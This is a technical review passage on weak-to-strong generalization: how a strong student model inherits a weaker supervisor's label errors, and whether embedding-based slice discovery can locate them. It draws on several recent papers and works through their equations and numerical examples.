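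The groups can still show a user what kinds of text the classifier gets wrong, which confidence cannot. In the grammar dataset, BERT accepted several sentences with a misplaced preposition, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on." A user who noticed this could look for other weak labels on sentences of this kind. SemSlicer, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), aims to find every text that fits a given description, so a user could check whether the classifier does badly on all of them.

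Edisa needs many more labels than a weak-to-strong user is likely to have. Hua and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples for every input to be searched, whereas 300 gold labels for 50,000 weakly labelled inputs would be one for every 167. Edisa was also sensitive to the number of dimensions in the embedding. Without compression from 1,024 dimensions, it flagged only one sentence in the grammar dataset, which BERT had classified correctly.

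Hua and colleagues tested different weights and lengths for the embedding, which helps in tuning a search but does not show which model's embedding to use. No text benchmark appears to vary the encoder while keeping the clustering method and the classifier fixed. No published experiment seems to have clustered a weak language model's errors in both its own embedding space and a stronger model's.

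When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes could still predict much of a model's success on factual questions and on one of the two maths datasets. Errors on such questions may therefore form recognisable groups by subject in any embedding that represents subject matter well. On GSM1K, the other maths dataset, the prediction depended on the structure of the problem, so an embedding that mainly reflects subject matter could miss those errors.

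## What weak-to-strong experiments say about the student's features

A strong language model can learn to judge a weaker model's answers well if it trains on answers marked right or wrong. In weak-to-strong training, however, the student learns from the weak labels, so its features may encode the mistakes that a user wants to find.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the kind of experiment that Mallen and Belrose later ran with public models. Besides the student, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's accuracy. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

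$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

In a test on ImageNet photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network with 56.6 per cent accuracy. The student was a linear classifier trained on the fixed features of DINO, a network pretrained without labels. The student reached 60.7 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 per cent with correct ones, so it recovered 58 per cent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

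A student can beat its supervisor without having better features. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a linear student with exactly the same features as its supervisor can beat it if the supervisor was trained with too little regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Such a student never beats a supervisor trained with the best amount of regularisation or more.

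### Errors that the student can predict

In a synthetic experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors. They used a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family to embed science exam questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first $k$ numbers of the embedding. Each one trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000. The student learned from those labels and was also a linear classifier, but it used the whole embedding, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the remaining numbers.

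This student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. On test questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some of the supervisor's errors. Agreement stayed below 100 per cent, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and light regularisation.

They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. If 70 per cent of the labels were correct and the student was right 90 per cent of the time, it would agree with only 66 per cent of equally noisy labels on new questions, because it would reproduce hardly any of the random errors.

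In the last version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor's labels had before the flips. For example, if the supervisor was right 80 per cent of the time and a fifth of its labels were then flipped, 68 per cent of the labels would be correct, but the student would return to about 80 per cent. Training removed the random errors, which the student could not predict, but kept the supervisor's own predictable errors.

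### How many errors students copy

With real supervisors, the measured agreement also shows how many errors a student copies. Let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy and $c$ the share of its errors that the student repeats. On a task with two possible answers, the student is right whenever it departs from a wrong label, and it follows that

$$\text{agreement}-\text{student's accuracy}=(2c-1)(1-a)$$

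Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the student answers 75 correctly and agrees with the supervisor on 85. The student has then copied 20 of the supervisor's 30 errors and contradicted five of its correct labels.

Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors were right. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, especially on examples the supervisors had got wrong, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit, at least with limited data.

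Adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels, reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student's agreement with the weak labels then fell below its accuracy. By the equation above, these students repeated fewer than half of the errors in the weak labels.

The kind of error also mattered. Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels on chosen examples, such as those with the longest prompts, to make several sets of labels as accurate as a weak model's. Students learned the errors on long prompts, which are easy to recognise, much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

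In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's label to the text of every prompt, so the student could copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra confidence term. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say because they learn from so much human text. The finding that larger students copy less may therefore not hold when the supervisors are people.

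### Finding errors and imitating them

These experiments show that when the weak supervisor's errors follow a pattern in the student's features, they are easier to find in those features but also easier for the student to learn. Testing separately whether the features predict the weak label and whether they predict the correct label helps show how strong this tradeoff is.

When the weak labels are flipped at random, the student's features predict the correct label but not which labels were flipped. The student's answers contradict many of the wrong labels, which exposes them. The mislabeled inputs have nothing in common for a description to capture, so slice discovery is useless here, but it is also hardly needed.

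When the supervisor uses part of the student's embedding, the embedding's features predict both the weak label and the correct one. A student trained on the weak labels repeats the supervisor's errors, so its answers expose few of them, but the errors still occupy a definite region of the embedding space. Suppose the supervisor answers "true" when $w\cdot z>0$, where $z$ is the student's embedding, and the correct answer is "true" when $v\cdot z>0$. The supervisor is wrong where the two signs differ. Among inputs with the weak label "true", a linear probe can therefore find every error from the sign of $v\cdot z$, given enough gold labels to estimate $v$.

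Clustering may still miss this region. If the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, an error rate of 30 per cent corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees between $w$ and $v$. The errors then fill two opposite wedges that run outwards from the centre, whereas k-means forms compact groups.

So the student is least able to correct the errors that slice discovery is best suited to describe. To remove these errors, a user has to find them with gold labels, preferably before the student learns them.

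### Neighbours with correct labels

Theory helps to explain when a student will copy a group of errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood of an input could be every input within a certain distance in an embedding space or, for text, every fluent paraphrase. Let $B$ be the wrongly labelled inputs of one true class and $A$ the correctly labelled ones. The data satisfy expansion with constants $c$ and $q$ if, for every part $U$ of $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of it,

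$$P\big(\mathcal N(U)\mid A\big)>c\,P(U\mid B)$$

where $\mathcal N(U)$ contains all the neighbours of $U$. In words, groups of wrongly labelled inputs must have many correctly labelled neighbours. If the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, it can't copy the errors without also getting many of those neighbours wrong.

Suppose a supervisor labels 25 cows on sand "camel" and correctly labels 475 cows on grass. If the student's embedding places cows near one another, the neighbours of the 25 might include 190 of the cows on grass. A student that treats neighbours alike would have to contradict those 190 correct labels to fit the 25 wrong ones, so calling all of them cows fits the labels better. If the embedding instead separates animals by background, the cows on sand have no neighbours among the cows on grass, and the student can copy all 25 errors without contradicting any of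 the correct labels.

Slice discovery works best when the wrong labels form a compact group, but such a group has few correctly labelled neighbours to stop the student from learning its errors. An embedding that mixes cows on sand with other cows may show no such group, but a user can still flag the cows on sand because their labels differ from those of the surrounding cows.

Lang and colleagues show how to check expansion on a finite sample and report evidence that it holds on real data, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope. They need expansion only for sets of mistakes the student could make. They also assume the supervisor is right on more than half the inputs it labels in each class.

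One of their examples shows how much the student's representation matters. The supervisor calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly by weighting only those two words. A linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text encoder, improves on the rules. Word counts expose the supervisor's rule almost as directly as the prompts in which Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's label.

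### The part of an error that the student keeps

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student when both are linear models on fixed features. For $n$ inputs, let $K$ be the table of inner products between their embeddings, restricted to the main directions in which the embeddings vary. They define

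$$P=\tfrac1n K\big(\tfrac1n K+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the total strength of regularisation. Multiplying a list of labels by $P$ keeps the patterns that the model can learn from its features and shrinks the others. A pattern whose eigenvalue in $K/n$ is nine times $\lambda$ keeps 90 per cent of its size.

Write $P_w$ for the supervisor, $P_s$ for the student and $y$ for the correct labels. The mean squared difference between a student trained on weak labels and one trained on correct labels is then approximately

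$$\Big\|P_s(I-P_w)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,y\Big\|^2$$

The factor $I-P_w$ leaves the supervisor's error, which is what the supervisor cannot learn. The factor $P_s$ then keeps the part of this error that the student's features can express.

In an example from the paper, the correct label $y$ is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor has one useful feature, $q=\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1. Its best prediction is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, so its error is

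$$y-\sqrt{0.6}\,q=0.4\,y-\sqrt{0.24}\,\zeta$$

The mean squared error is $0.16+0.24=0.4$. The student has $y$ as a feature but no feature related to $\zeta$. It therefore learns the first part of the error but not the second, so its test error is 0.16.

In the example, the supervisor's error is independent of $q$, so searching the supervisor's useful feature without gold labels would find nothing. The student's feature predicts the $0.4\,y$ part of the error, which is the part the student copies. The feature doesn't predict the rest, but the rest does no harm because the student doesn't learn it. A user could recover the whole error by comparing the student's feature with the weak label, but would need some gold labels to know that this feature gives the correct answer.

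In the example, the student has many high-dimensional noise features, which let it fit the weak labels in its training set almost perfectly, even though it corrects part of the error on new inputs. Comparing its answers with the weak labels would therefore be informative on new inputs but show almost nothing on the inputs it trained on.

Xue and colleagues tested the theory with a quantity that needs no correct labels, the largest factor by which $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any list of labels. A high value means that the student could learn a lot that the supervisor gets wrong. They kept one student fixed in each of three experiments and varied the supervisor:

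| Task | Student | Supervisors | Trained part of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Last layer |
| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text encoders | Last layer |
| Science questions, reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

The quantity correlated strongly with the student's error in all three. In a subset of the Qwen-7B experiments, it also predicted the error better than the dimension of the supervisor's activations did. To calculate it, a user would have to choose a cut-off for the main directions and a value for the regularisation.

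For Qwen-7B, embeddings from the last layer gave worse results than activations from the whole network. Xue and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning changing several layers at once. Slice discovery usually uses last-layer embeddings, so a poor result may not mean that the student lacks the relevant information. The quantity Xue and colleagues compute is also a single number for each pair of models, so it could help someone choose a supervisor but can't identify which labels are wrong.

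### Overlap detection

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, sort individual inputs by the patterns they contain. They assume that an input can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. The supervisor labels inputs with the easy pattern fairly well and inputs with only the hard pattern badly. Inputs with both patterns, called overlap points, are valuable because their labels are mostly right and the student can learn the hard pattern from them.

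Their algorithm first sets aside the inputs on which the supervisor is least confident and treats them as having only the hard pattern. It then scores each remaining input by its largest absolute inner product with any of the inputs set aside. High scores indicate overlap points. The algorithm chooses the cut-offs for confidence and score with a standard method for detecting abrupt changes in a sequence of values.

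The first step thus uses the supervisor's confidence, rather than a search of the student's space, to find unreliable labels. In the theoretical model, this works perfectly because the supervisor has no information about inputs with only the hard pattern and gives each answer a probability of one half. A real supervisor can be confidently wrong, as it may be about cows on sand, and this step would then miss the errors.

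The second step uses distances in an embedding space and becomes less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the hard pattern shifts an input by 3 and every dimension has independent noise with variance 1. With 10 dimensions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that an overlap point has a larger signed inner product with a given hard-only input of its class than an easy-only point does. With 500 dimensions, the chance falls to 61 per cent.

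Shin and colleagues tested the method on 19 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and a linear classifier on Llama3 8B as the student. They varied the proportion of detected overlap points in the training data from 0 to 100 per cent. The student's accuracy generally rose with this proportion, although on some datasets it stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy or fell below it. When a dataset had few overlap points, high proportions left little data to train on.

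This is indirect evidence about finding wrong labels. Raising the proportion of overlap points also removes inputs on which the supervisor was unsure, so part of the gain may come from dropping doubtful labels. In a simulation where Shin and colleagues knew which patterns each input contained, most of the gain was on inputs with only the hard pattern, as their theory predicts.

Shin and colleagues also used the method to choose between two data sources, one with 90 per cent detected overlap points and the other with 10 per cent. On Amazon reviews and a dialogue comprehension task, this gave better students than sampling the sources at random. The researchers don't expect such gains where overlap points are rare or hard to detect.

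### Before or after training on weak labels

Training on weak labels changes the student's embedding, so a user has to choose which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to use. If cows on sand have the weak label "camel", neural collapse may draw them towards the camels, which would make the two animals harder to tell apart when searching the later features.

The theory of Moniri and Hassani includes a similar risk. In their non-linear model, the correct label is

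$$y=\sigma_e(x\cdot\beta_e)+\sigma_h(x\cdot\beta_h)$$

where $\beta_e$ is a direction that is easy to learn from the task's data and $\beta_h$ is one that is hard to learn. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary is easy but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard but useful in many tasks. They measure whether a network has learned a direction by how strongly its first layer responds to it, $\lVert W\beta\rVert$.

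After one step of training on correct labels, the supervisor responds to the easy direction but not to the hard one. The student already responds to the hard direction from pretraining. One step on the supervisor's labels teaches it the easy direction too, and it keeps the hard one. Moniri and Hassani note that much more training on these labels could make the student forget the hard direction, which matters for finding errors because the supervisor makes them by ignoring it. They prove the result only for a single step, and their simulations cover only the linear models, so forgetting remains a conjecture for real language models.

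Burns and colleagues found some evidence in favour of later features. They trained linear classifiers on the student's last-layer features using correct labels and averaged the test accuracy over several language tasks:

| Student | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained features, linear classifier | 72% |
| Features after training on weak labels, linear classifier | 78% |
| Whole model trained on correct labels | 82% |

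Training on weak labels therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the features, despite the errors in those labels. Kirichenko and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers that relied on backgrounds.

A more accurate classifier should also be better at flagging wrong labels. Suppose the weak labels are 70 per cent accurate, the classifier's mistakes are independent of the supervisor's, and a user flags every input on which the two disagree. With the pretrained features, 52 per cent of the flagged labels would be wrong, and the user would find 72 per cent of all wrong labels. With the later features, those figures would be 60 and 78 per cent.

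A student that has learned from the supervisor is unlikely to make mistakes independently of it. If the later classifier and the supervisor are both wrong on the same 15 per cent of inputs, 68 per cent of the flagged labels would be wrong, but the flags would catch only half of all the wrong labels. They would miss the errors that the student had learned from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues did not measure how much the two sets of mistakes overlap.

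Their classifiers were also tested on new inputs, whereas a user wants to check the labels the student trained on. The student's features are more likely to have absorbed errors in those labels. Jain and colleagues saw this in an image network that had memorised its training set, although Bai and colleagues found that longer training separated mislabelled aeroplanes from real automobiles more clearly. A user could avoid the problem by splitting the weakly labelled inputs in half, training one copy of the student on each half, and embedding each half with the copy that had not trained on it. The two runs together take about as much computation as one run on all the data.

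Stopping early may also help. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point, chosen using correct test labels, raised PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. A user with 300 gold labels could measure a checkpoint's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to detect a large decline.

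The student can also adapt to a task without seeing any weak labels. Before training students to predict which answers people prefer, Burns and colleagues trained them to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The student's features after this first step could not have absorbed the supervisor's errors, because the student had not yet seen the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues did not test whether the errors were easier to find in those features.

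For slice discovery, the pretrained student is still the safer starting point. The 78 per cent result is a good reason to try a briefly trained student too, as long as it embeds inputs it did not train on.

### Direct evidence on all three spaces

None of these five papers groups one weak supervisor's errors in all three embedding spaces (the supervisor's own, the student's and an outside encoder's). Burns and colleagues tested how well the student's features predict correct answers, but did not look for clusters of the supervisor's errors in those features. Shin and colleagues combined the supervisor's confidence with one set of embeddings. The papers by Lang and colleagues and by Moniri and Hassani are mainly theoretical.

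Xue and colleagues come closest to answering the question, because they calculated $P_w$ and $P_s$ from the features of both models. Models like their 22 text encoders could serve as outside encoders, but the experiment used them as supervisors. The strong correlations show that the relation between the two models' features helps predict how well the student will do, but not in which space a user would find the most wrong labels.
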